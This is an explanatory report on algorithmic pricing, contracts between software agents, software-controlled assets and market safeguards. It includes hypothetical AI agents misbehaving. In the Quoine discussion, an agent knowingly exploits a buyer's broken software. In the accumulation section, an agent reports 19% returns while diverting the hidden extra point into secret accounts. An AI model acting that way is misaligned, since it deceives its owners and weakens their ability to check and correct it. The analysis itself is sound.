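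In the 2020 version, margins in two-station markets took about a year to rise clearly. After both stations adopted the software, the estimated increase was 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six and 3.9 cents after that. Only the last increase is statistically significant at the 5% level. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete, since programs that simply competed badly would have raised margins at once. The estimates are also consistent with a steady rise from the start, which would fit the learning explanation about as well.

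After both stations adopted pricing software, each was 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match an increase. Part of this result comes from the method, which used fast reactions as one sign of adoption, but that wouldn't explain why stations reacted faster only to price cuts. Quick matching also doesn't prove that a threat kept margins high, as the later audit of Calvano and colleagues' laboratory programs showed.

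### What if the stations had no software?

The study's main weakness is that nobody has confirmed which stations had pricing software. A new manager or policy could also change several aspects of a station's pricing in the same month, and the brand-based prediction would also reflect a policy change across a whole brand. The results held when the researchers excluded Aral stations and, separately, markets with a Shell station. This makes it less likely that one large brand's policy explains the results.

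Assad and colleagues argue that their mistakes in labelling adopters make the effect look smaller than it is. This is true of a simple comparison between adopters and other stations, but the brand method can exaggerate the effect. Suppose a brand's support leads 40 of its 100 stations to adopt, and each gains 1 cent a litre. The average gain across all 100 stations is 0.4 cents. If the researchers identify only 20 of the 40 adopters, they divide 0.4 by 0.2 and conclude that each adopter gained 2 cents. Missing adopters would therefore inflate the estimates, but it would not explain why only stations with competitors gained.

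The 38% figure is also based on few markets. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, and the 95% range is roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The study also tests Brown and MacKay's explanation and finds no significant change in a station's margin when only its rival adopted. Petrol therefore doesn't seem to follow the pattern of the drug retailers, although the estimate for such markets is too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 9%.

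Even the vendors' role is uncertain. The trade magazine said that software from a Danish company, a2i Systems, had been on sale in Germany since the summer of 2017. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, writes that German stations widely adopted it. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market. Other vendors had contracts with German brands, but vendors and stations keep such matters secret.

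Station owners who use such software may know little about how it sets prices. One vendor says 80–90% of them keep its default settings. Drivers can compare every station's price on their phones, but they can't tell from an app whether all the prices nearby are too high. The competition authority has the same prices, but it would have to ask who uses which program.

### Rents and shared data

Rent-setting software in the United States is a different case because competing landlords often buy it from the same company. RealPage, the largest vendor, collected data on rents and leases from landlords, including unpublished figures, and recommended rents to them. For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) searched archived surveys, press releases and social media profiles to find out which management companies used pricing software between 2005 and 2019. This gave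 them direct evidence of adoption, which the German researchers lacked.

Among other things, the software reacted faster to market conditions. In the recession of 2008–2010, landlords who used it charged less than similar landlords who didn't, and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and filled fewer.

Calder-Wang and Kim then tested for coordination between landlords. Suppose a landlord raises the rent and loses two tenants, one of whom moves to another landlord's building that uses the same software. The first landlord loses two tenants, but the two landlords together lose only one, so a program that maximised their joint profit would recommend a higher rent than one that maximised each landlord's own profit. The researchers estimated how readily renters in ten cities switch between buildings, then calculated what landlords' costs would have to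 be under each assumption. The costs were more believable if landlords using the same software were maximising joint profit, but not if users of rival products were doing so together. After RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, the test for the combined company was inconclusive.

Estimates of the cost to renters differ widely:

| Source | Extra rent per apartment per month |
|---|---|
| White House economists, December 2024 | $70 |
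| Calder-Wang and Kim, paper of 18 February 2026 | $25 |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides of 24 February 2026 | $53 |

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gives the highest figure, 4% of rent, or $3.8 billion in 2023. The council assumed that coordination was happening, relying on earlier work by Calder-Wang and Kim, so its estimate isn't independent confirmation. The slides don't explain why their figure is twice the paper's. All three figures are differences between two calculated prices, not observed rent increases. They leave out any effect on landlords without the software, who may raise their rents when competitors do. A cost of a few per cent of rent seems the safest reading.

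Better information could also change rents without coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to separate the effect of information from that of coordination (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026).

### The RealPage cases

Renters began suing RealPage in October 2022. The Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024, and the department later added six large landlords to the case. As the Council of Economic Advisers describes the complaint, RealPage pressed landlords to let the software accept its own recommendations automatically, and a landlord who wanted to reject one had to give a business reason for each floor plan.

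The court considered how much of their pricing the landlords had delegated to software. American courts treat an ordinary price-fixing agreement as illegal without examining its effects, but the judge in the renters' case applied the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an arrangement's harms and benefits. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the judge's reasons included that the landlords had not fully delegated pricing to the algorithm and had not communicated directly with each other. By this reasoning, landlords are legally safer if their staff could have overruled the software, even if they seldom did.

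The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. The settlement would let RealPage keep selling its software, but the software could no longer use competitors' unpublished data when recommending rents. It could be trained only on older data that exclude current leases, as Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* explains, and could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. According to the Justice Department, RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed monitor.

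A lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The German study gives this objection some support, since petrol prices there are published minute by minute and margins apparently rose anyway. But it matters whether the stations' programs learned separately or came from a vendor that coordinated them, and the researchers couldn't tell.

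### What the code would reveal

Much of the ignorance in these markets comes from trade secrecy and would end if every company published its code, but the rest would remain.

| Case | What secrecy hides | What one firm's code wouldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fly book | Each seller's rule | That the two rules together make the price explode |
| Drug retailers | How each program replies to rivals | What prices would be if all were equally fast |
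| Petrol | Who uses which program, and how it learns | Why two trained programs settled on high margins |
| Rents | Which data go in and what the program maximises | How much rents rose as a result |

Secrecy matters most for rents. An engineer with the code could probably tell quickly whether a program maximises one landlord's profit or a group's. Calder-Wang and Kim had to build a statistical model of ten cities to address that question, and they write that they "do not and cannot explain" how the coordination arises. In their slides, they add that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion". RealPage publicly says that a building's own data determine whether its rent should go up or down, while pooled data help to determine by how much. Renters can't check this, and a landlord who sees only the recommended rent can't easily do so either.

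In the drug and book cases, anyone who had all the firms' rules could work out the prices by arithmetic. The petrol case is harder if the programs really learned their behavior. An investigator might then have to run both stations' programs together and experiment on them, as in the laboratory.

### New laws on shared algorithms

McQuade (2025) argues in a law review note that existing antitrust law doesn't deal adequately with schemes like RealPage's and that new legislation is needed. San Francisco and several other cities had already banned some rent-setting software, and states followed in autumn 2025:

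| State | What the law covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Software that pools data from several landlords and recommends rents or lease terms | Signed in October 2025, with a start date of 15 December 2025. RealPage sued in November to block it, arguing that it restricts free speech |
| California | Pricing algorithms in any industry that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
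| Connecticut | Landlords' use of rent-setting software that relies on competitors' unpublished data | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

Colorado's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it in May 2025.

California's law forbids firms to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce anyone into adopting the prices it recommends, but it doesn't ban such algorithms outright. It also makes these cases easier to get past the first stage, when plaintiffs haven't yet seen the defendants' documents. This change may matter most for human understanding, because a lawsuit that passes that stage can force a company to hand over its code.

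These laws would cover few of the other cases. The two booksellers and the drug retailers each followed their own rules, and a fast retailer can react to a slow one without shared software. The laws also wouldn't cover two petrol stations whose programs learned separately. If the stations had bought the same program, a law like California's might apply, but the authorities would first have to find out that the program was shared. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software for that reason.

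## What agents can sign, own and accumulate

The new laws on shared pricing algorithms apply to the firms that sell or use them, because nobody can sue or fine a program. Similarly, under contract law, two programs can make a deal that no person has read, but it binds the people or firms they act for, and those people or firms own any property that changes hands. Some legal scholars think software could get around this and hold assets without a human owner. Even without that, agents may control assets if people own everything on paper and leave the decisions to them.

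### Contracts nobody has read

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), written by the Uniform Law Commission as a model law for American states, allows for contracts between machines. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing it, which would cover both the shopping agent and the seller's pricing program in the water-filter example. Under its main rule, as it appears in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached.

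The official comments on the Act give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stocks run low. The supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges the shipment. The contract binds both firms although nobody at either has seen it. The comments call an electronic agent a tool and attribute its actions to the person who uses it.

In 1999 the drafters expected that programs might one day learn from experience and write their own new instructions, and they left courts free to adapt the definition if that happened. A company therefore probably can't escape a bad purchase by arguing that its agent learned to make it. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about discounted bereavement fares, the airline similarly argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the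 airline to compensate the passenger.

The Act gives people a special right to cancel some orders they place by mistake, but the right doesn't cover mistakes made by their agents. Suppose a customer types 11 filters instead of 1 in an automated shop that gives her no chance to correct the order. She can cancel if she tells the seller promptly, sends the filters back and hasn't benefited from them. If she asks for one filter and her own agent orders 11, she can't use this right, because under the comments this counts as a system error. She would usually have to rely on the general law of mistake, under which it often matters whether the seller knew, or had reason to know, that something was wrong.

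If the seller is also using a program, a court has to decide what it means for the seller to know something.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

On 19 April 2017, a program belonging to B2C2, an English trading firm, sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for 3,093 bitcoin on an exchange run by Quoine, a company in Singapore. At the market rate, the ether would have sold for about 12 bitcoin. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment of the Singapore Court of Appeal, explains how this happened.

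Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords but forgotten to update the program that posted standing offers to buy and sell on its exchange. This program copied prices from other exchanges and made about 98% of the market-making trades. Without the new passwords it couldn't get outside prices or post new offers, and the old ones gradually ran out. The exchange's software used the remaining offers to check whether customers could repay their loans. It wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay, and began buying ether for them at the best price available, however high.

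B2C2's program normally set its price from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had realised that it would stop working if there were too few offers, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. When the offers ran out, the program quoted roughly that price, and the exchange's software accepted it 13 times. As in the water-filter price spiral, every program followed a rule that a person had written, but nobody had foreseen how the rules would interact.

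Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's terms described a completed trade as irreversible. Quoine mainly argued that the trades had never been valid, because the buyers had made a mistake.

In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also cancel a contract if the other side didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

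The trial judge looked at what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program. Boonen had first set a much higher fallback price, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. He knew the program would quote this price if the offers ran out, but saw no real chance that anyone would pay it. The judge found his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and ruled against Quoine. Quoine had wanted the judge to imagine the traders meeting in person on a trading floor, where the absurd price would have been obvious. The judge considered this artificial, since both sides had chosen to trade by program.

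Four of the five appeal judges agreed that Quoine had broken its contract, but they extended the period in which the programmer's knowledge counts. This period runs from the writing of the program until the program makes the contract, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. A firm therefore can't learn that the other side may be mistaken and leave its program running to take advantage, as Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts* explains. The majority also held that the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange worked, which Asia Law Network distinguishes from a mistake about a term of the contract.

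The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have allowed a court to set the trades aside if any reasonable person who knew the circumstances could see that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

### When nobody chose the price

RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the majority focused on the programmer because a program must stay within limits its programmer set. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. They equated this with doing only what somebody had programmed it to do.

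A learned program can be deterministic in the court's sense even though no person chose its responses. Once trained, each of Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs always responds to the same pair of past prices with the same price, which no person picked. The important fact about B2C2's program was that Boonen had picked the number 10 and could tell a judge why.

Suppose B2C2 had used a language-model agent with an instruction to make as much money as possible. The agent sees a buyer offering 250 times the market price, writes in its notes that the buyer's software must be broken, and sells. Neither the people who trained the model nor the trader who wrote the instruction knows about the offer. On a strict reading of the majority's test, nobody knew about the mistake, so the sale stands. If an employee had written the same note, a court would normally have treated the firm as knowing what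 the employee knew. The firm would therefore face less legal risk with an agent than with an employee, and the least risk if nobody read the agent's notes.

Judges could remove this incentive by treating an agent's notes as part of the firm's knowledge. That would fit the American approach of attributing an agent's actions to its user. But a language model's notes may not show why it acted, and a firm could choose an agent that keeps none. Judges could also ask what a careful firm should have expected from an agent with those instructions. The looser Singapore rule already allows this test, but the test would be hard to apply to software that even its developer can't predict.

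Mance's test seems better suited to machine-learned programs, because a judge can apply it without finding a programmer who chose the price. It would make some trades less certain, since an absurd price and a very good one differ only in degree. It would also catch only extreme mistakes, so it would not have helped the Anthropic employees whose weaker agents paid a couple of dollars too much in the company's trial market.

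### Wallets without a human key-holder

An agent that signs contracts for a firm still owns nothing itself. The simplest way for software to hold assets is a cryptocurrency wallet, which is essentially a pair of matching numbers, a public key and a private key. Anyone can send coins to the address that comes from the public key. To spend them, the holder signs an order with the private key, and the network checks the signature but not who or what produced it. If a program created its own private key and stored it where no person could read it, only the program could spend the coins.

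Holding the key would give the program control of the coins, but not ownership in any sense that a court has recognised. If a thief tricked the program into handing over the key, the program couldn't sue. A judge could order the person running the computer to switch it off, although the coins might then be lost for good. The legal status of the coins can also be uncertain. In the Quoine case, the trial judge treated bitcoin as property that one person can hold in trust for another, but the appeal judges left the question open.

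A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. The programs pay the money out under conditions written into their code. In most DAOs, people who own the organisation's tokens vote on how to spend the money, so DAOs are less autonomous than their name suggests. People can also sometimes override what the code does. In 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in an early example called The DAO and took about $50 million worth of ether. Most of the network's users then agreed to change the ledger so that investors could get their money back.

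American courts have looked for the people behind DAOs. In 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO after accepting that regulators could sue it as an unincorporated association. In 2024 another judge let a lawsuit continue on the theory that Lido DAO was a general partnership and that several of its large investors were partners. A court may therefore treat people who set up an organisation without owners as partners, who can be personally liable for its debts.

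### A company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that ordinary American company law already offers a more secure route. In his method, someone sets up a limited liability company, a common type of business whose owners are called members, and gives it an operating agreement that commits it to follow a particular program's decisions. The founder then resigns, leaving it with no members. The company can still own land, hire people and sue in its own name, but the program makes its decisions.

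The obvious obstacle is that many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. If a court disagreed, two companies might each become the other's only member, so that both had one.

Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, objected that legislators never meant to permit ownerless companies and that courts wouldn't interpret the laws this way. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thought the method could work and found this alarming. States compete for company registrations, so a state that closed the gap might only drive companies to register in other states.

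No court appears to have ruled on such a company. Judges have sometimes assumed that machines can't own property. In 2025, for example, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an AI system can't be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because the author is normally the first owner of the copyright. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. But Bayern's argument doesn't require AI to be a legal person, because the company already is one.

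A memberless company would still need a bank account, and banks usually have to identify the people who own or control a business customer. It would be easier to keep one human owner who never questions what the program does. The company would be legal, and the program would have nearly as much freedom. Bayern's scheme therefore matters most if people want to prevent themselves, or their heirs, from taking back control.

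### A small share that grows faster

If software did control a separate pool of capital, the pool could start small and still become very large. Suppose it begins with 0.1% of an economy's capital and grows by 20% a year, while the rest grows by 3%. The ratio between the pool and the rest then rises by a factor of 1.20 / 1.03, or about 1.165, each year. The pool makes up half of all capital when this ratio reaches 1:

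years to reach half = ln(99.9 / 0.1) / ln(1.20 / 1.03) ≈ 6.91 / 0.153 ≈ 45

| Year | Share of all capital |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 8.9% |
| 40 | 31% |
| 45 | 49% |
| 50 | 67% |

Hardly anyone would notice for the first twenty years. The rest of the capital nearly quadruples in 45 years, so its owners would feel richer throughout. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

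The result depends on leaving the returns in the pool. If the pool has human owners who withdraw and spend the 17-point difference every year, then for each $1 million they own, the pool earns $200,000, they take $170,000, and $30,000 stays invested. The pool then grows by 3% a year, the same rate as other capital, so its share stays at 0.1%. If they withdraw only half of the difference, the pool takes about 87 years to reach half of all capital. With a 50% tax on its returns and no withdrawals, it would take about 105 years.

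A pool of money is unlikely to grow by 20% a year for 45 years while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. It would grow more than 3,600-fold, and its rivals would have decades to copy its methods. But a smaller advantage would also compound, and the same arithmetic applies whether the pool belongs to a program or to a few rich people who let a program manage it. The two cases would look the same in figures for the whole economy, although they differ in who could spend the money.

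### Who keeps the income?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people would keep what their AI systems earn because people own the capital. He accepts that wages could disappear, but people would still have this income and could use AI advisers to invest it. He also sees no competitive reason to let AI systems own property, because a company owner can let her agents make as much money as possible without supervising them and still keep the profit.

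Davidson expects that any wages AI systems earned would fall towards the cost of the computing power they run on, because the systems are easy to copy. They would then have little to save, and governments could tax whatever was left. Some commenters objected that competition also pushes companies' revenue towards their costs, yet some companies still make a profit and build up lasting advantages.

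Davidson does expect wealth to become highly concentrated among people, which fits the arithmetic. If a few families own the fast-growing 0.1% and reinvest everything, they will own half of the economy's capital after 45 years. He suggests that governments could use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital and forbid people to spend more than the interest. This would guarantee them an income but wouldn't preserve their share of the economy. Someone who spends all her interest keeps the same amount of capital, so in an economy growing by 3% a year her share halves in about 23 years.

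Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers Davidson was criticising, replied in a comment. He doubted that people could own a share of everything while technology was transforming the economy, because it is hard to know which investments to hold. Davidson answered that people's AI advisers would choose for them, as venture capitalists do for investors now. Another commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. But such barriers would affect most AI systems too, so they are better evidence that wealth will concentrate among well-connected people than that it will pass to software.

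Kulveit also argued that property rights and taxes work only if a state enforces them, so people who live on capital income depend more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more, since property already depends on the state completely. One answer in the comments was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. This seems right, since full automation would take away the wages people could fall back on if a government stopped protecting their property.

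Kulveit argued that money can come in under somebody's name without that person having much say over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can no longer help decide customs duties or spend the proceeds, as medieval kings could. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne when he defied Parliament. The example is therefore poor evidence that owners would fail to notice a gradual loss of power, but it does show that a title can survive long after the power has gone.

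Davidson also thinks that all humans are likely to lose power only if the software is misaligned, while Kulveit thinks it could happen even if AI systems did what their developers wanted and approved of. Kulveit expects a government's or company's AI to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. Davidson asked why those people wouldn't see this coming and change the software's goals. Part of the answer from Kulveit's side was that leaders might knowingly accept the trade, for example by staying rich and powerful for a hundred years and leaving their AI uncontrolled afterwards.

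Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. In his version, people have to use AI systems to compete, but the systems return only a tiny amount of value to them and use more than 99% for their own aims. He found this coherent but not very likely, because owners would have strong reasons to want honest advice.

A much smaller leak could add up too. Suppose an agent earns 20% a year for its owner but reports 19%, and moves the remaining percentage point to hidden accounts that also grow by 20% a year. If both the owner and the agent reinvest everything, the hidden accounts hold 31% of the money after 45 years. An auditor who could see all the accounts might find the leak in the first year. Davidson's argument therefore depends on people still being able to check what their agents do. Catalini and colleagues expect such checks to become unaffordable for much of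 the economy.

### Owning something and directing it

In small ways, legal owners already let software direct what they own. Andon Labs is responsible for its San Francisco store, but its agent Luna runs it. A landlord who accepts every recommendation from rent-setting software owns the building but doesn't really decide the rent. This kind of delegation isn't new. Savers have long owned shares through funds whose managers they have never met, and most people seem content with that.

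Ownership still gives people the right to overrule the agents they use. Andon Labs can dismiss Luna, and the landlord can reject a recommendation. That right is worth less if the owner can't tell when to use it or can't afford to.

Reinvestment is a good example because the result of the accumulation sum depends entirely on it. Suppose two owners have identical legal rights to a fund that returns 20% a year. One withdraws 17 points of that each year to spend on her family and her town. The other asks his agent what to do each year, and it always recommends reinvesting. His wealth soon far exceeds hers, but after 45 years he hasn't spent any of it, and the agent has chosen every investment. He has merely been thrifty if he understood the choice and could have withdrawn the money. But if he no longer knew enough to question the advice, the agent directed the money without owning any of it.

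Davidson might not object to the agent making these decisions. He thinks people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to an AI that really served them could increase their control over their lives. But he would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any company run entirely by AI, unless there was strong evidence that the AI could be trusted.

### What agents buy and trade in late 2026

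So far, consumers have hardly let AI agents spend their money. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that outside agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween. Uber handled about 320 million rides and deliveries that week, so agents booked roughly one in every 635,000. *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer* (Brodzinski, 2026) gives four rides as the total for a quarter, but *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (TechSpot, 2026) also reports the figure as covering one week, as Osmonbekov does.

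Other companies gave similar accounts. PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026) reported in August that purchases by agents had not yet made a difference to DoorDash. In late October, DoorDash's chief executive said agents had placed "maybe several hundred" orders in total, while the company delivers billions a year. Airbnb, which takes nearly half a million bookings a day, described the number from agents as very small.

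Two of the best-known personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, had launched only in September. Uber's chief executive pointed out that a typical customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food, so an agent can't save much time. Airbnb's chief executive argued that people enjoy planning their trips. Brodzinski isn't convinced that this applies to a ride home and thinks the main obstacle is that people don't trust agents with money.

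The executives may have been glad to report low numbers, since a successful outside agent could come between them and their customers. The figures also exclude the companies' own AI tools. For example, Uber Eats customers can upload a handwritten shopping list and have AI fill the basket. Uber says these baskets are about twice the average size. The customer still places the order, but the software chooses some of the items.

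The payments company Stripe reported much faster growth. Brodzinski notes that agents' purchases through Link, its payment service, rose 38-fold in a month, but Stripe gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 100 purchases to 3,800 or from a million to 38 million. Low figures can also go out of date quickly. Agents' share of Uber's orders would have to double about 18 times to reach half, which would take about 18 months if it doubled every month and 18 years if it doubled every year.

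Older trading programs operate on a much larger scale. Fast trading firms did about a third of E-mini trading just before the 2010 flash crash and more than half of the trading during the October 2014 bond rally.

The programs control less wealth than their trading volume suggests, because they sell most of what they buy almost at once. During the four days that ended with the flash crash, the fastest E-mini traders together never held contracts worth more than about $220 million, and their human owners kept the profits.

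## Measures to keep automated markets understandable

AI agents currently buy so little that nearly all the measures with a track record come from financial markets. Regulators mostly introduced them after a crash to limit losses or catch cheats, and seldom to keep a market understandable. Some still help people reconstruct what happened or step in when a program goes wrong, but they do much less to help anyone explain a program or predict what it will do next.

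### Trading pauses and price bands

American exchanges introduced market-wide pauses after the crash of October 1987. For most of the day, share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The index reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Traders already knew why shares were falling, so they could use the pauses to find cash and buyers rather than to work out what was happening.

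The 2010 flash crash was too small to trigger a market-wide pause, so the SEC and the exchanges wrote rules for individual shares. Starting in 2013, they phased in price bands around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company, the band normally extends 5% either side of the average. If the average is $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. These bands would have prevented the sale of a $40 share for $17 in 2010.

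The five-second pause in E-mini futures that year is the usual evidence that pauses work, because the price steadied straight afterwards. It is only one case, and the buyers may have been about to return anyway. Pauses have also made matters worse by removing information people needed to judge prices. On 24 August 2015, price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price should follow the value of the shares it holds, but traders couldn't work out that value while some shares weren't trading, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

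China introduced market-wide pauses in January 2016. A 5% move stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Traders who expected a pause rushed to sell before it began. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator dropped the scheme after four days of trading. Price bands also depend on software that can fail. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the American bands led to pauses in about 40 shares, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth over $600,000 each, briefly traded at about $185.

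Pauses mainly help people intervene. A five-minute pause is long enough to see that a price is absurd and switch a program off, but seldom long enough to find out what went wrong. Knight Capital's engineers had 45 minutes and still guessed wrong about the cause. Price bands also have a limitation, because they only restrict how far a price can move from its recent level. A 5% band would have stopped the water-filter price spiral in its first round, when the price rose by 7.8%, but it would never have caught the slow rise in German petrol stations' margins.

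### Limits checked before an order goes out

In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders automatically against preset limits before they reach an exchange. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but did not enforce it. Those positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit could have stopped the orders almost at once, even though nobody at the firm remembered what Power Peg did.

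A limit can protect a firm whose staff don't understand its software. But someone has to set the limit, which requires a rough idea of what normal trading looks like. In 2022, Citigroup's controls blocked only a little over half of a trader's mistaken order. When a check works, there is no crash to study, so the public record consists mostly of failures, and nobody can say how many accidents the rule has prevented.

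Limits on individual firms don't cap their combined trading. If 50 firms each sell $100 million of futures at once, each may be within its limits, but together they sell $5 billion, more than the sale that preceded the 2010 crash. The checks delay every order slightly and sometimes block a good one. They also cost about the same to build whether a broker handles a thousand orders or a billion, which favours large brokers.

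### A record of every order

The Consolidated Audit Trail, an American database, is the most ambitious attempt to make market activity easier to reconstruct. It records and links every order, change, cancellation and trade in listed shares and options. In the order-routing example, an investigator could use it to follow the customer's parent order to its three child orders.

Investigators used to assemble such a history themselves. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes how regulators sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper for decades, then switched to electronic requests in the late 1980s. Shares and options later got separate tracking systems, and combining the records was slow and prone to error. According to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, this was a large part of why the SEC took months to reconstruct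 the 2010 crash.

The SEC proposed the new database less than three weeks after the crash, but it took 14 years to complete:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the database |
| July 2012 | The SEC orders exchanges to plan it |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the plan and expects running costs of about $56 million a year |
| July 2024 | The exchanges report that it is complete |
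| November 2024 | The exchanges approve a 2025 budget of more than $248 million |
| November 2026 | The SEC proposes to take it over |

The consolidated audit trail cost over $500 million to build, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. Running it has cost more than expected, partly because there is more trading. The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, and the actual number has been much higher. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and brokers, says the exchanges also built most of the system in a hurry between 2020 and 2024 without proper control of the total cost. Savings have brought the 2026 budget down to $156 million. Even the 2025 budget was about a third of one per cent of the securities industry's 2024 pre-tax income, as reported by Better Markets.

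There is no good public evidence that the database has made reconstructing crashes faster. Better Markets defends it by citing three enforcement cases, on front-running, spoofing and insider trading. These show that investigators can use the database to follow individual traders, but none involved reconstructing a crash. SEC staff used early data from it in their report on the surge in GameStop shares in January 2021. That report took more than eight months, compared with five for the report on the 2010 crash, though the database was incomplete and the staff were answering different questions.

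The database would also have missed the start of the 2010 crash, because it covers shares and options but not futures. It would have shown individual shares falling to a penny, but not the fund company's E-mini sales or Sarao's cancelled orders. It also doesn't cover government bonds, so it would have been of little use for the October 2014 rally.

Imprecise clocks are another weakness. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that financial firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two firms' clocks could therefore differ by a tenth of a second. During the busiest 14 seconds of the 2010 crash, high-frequency traders exchanged about 190 contracts every tenth of a second. An exchange records the order in which it receives messages, but an investigator comparing decisions at two firms often couldn't tell from their clocks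 which came first.

The other main drawback is surveillance. Investment trade groups have called the database an "Orwellian" threat to privacy, according to PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups*. Since 2020 the SEC has let exchanges leave out social security numbers, and since 2025 it has also let them leave out American investors' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators now often have to go back to the older request system to find out who is behind an account.

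Other savings affect reconstruction more directly. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements* explains that the SEC has relaxed the requirement to link orders by the next day. In March 2026 the SEC reduced how long the system must keep data, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Better Markets complains that the exchanges can now delete records after three years, although the SEC generally has five years to bring a fraud case. Prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao. In a similar case involving shares, the records might no longer exist by then.

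On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule that created the database, as Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. The database would continue, but the SEC would own and run it in place of 29 exchanges and associations. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data. Congress would pay for the system, which would spare the industry the fees but make the system depend on congressional budgets. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

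### Auctions instead of a race

Regulators could also slow trading down. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, argues that exchanges reward speed too much because they handle messages one at a time, in order of arrival. It describes a cable that cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time for messages between New York and Chicago from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a price gap between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. Traders still made about as much from each gap, so faster technology had mostly changed which traders made the money.

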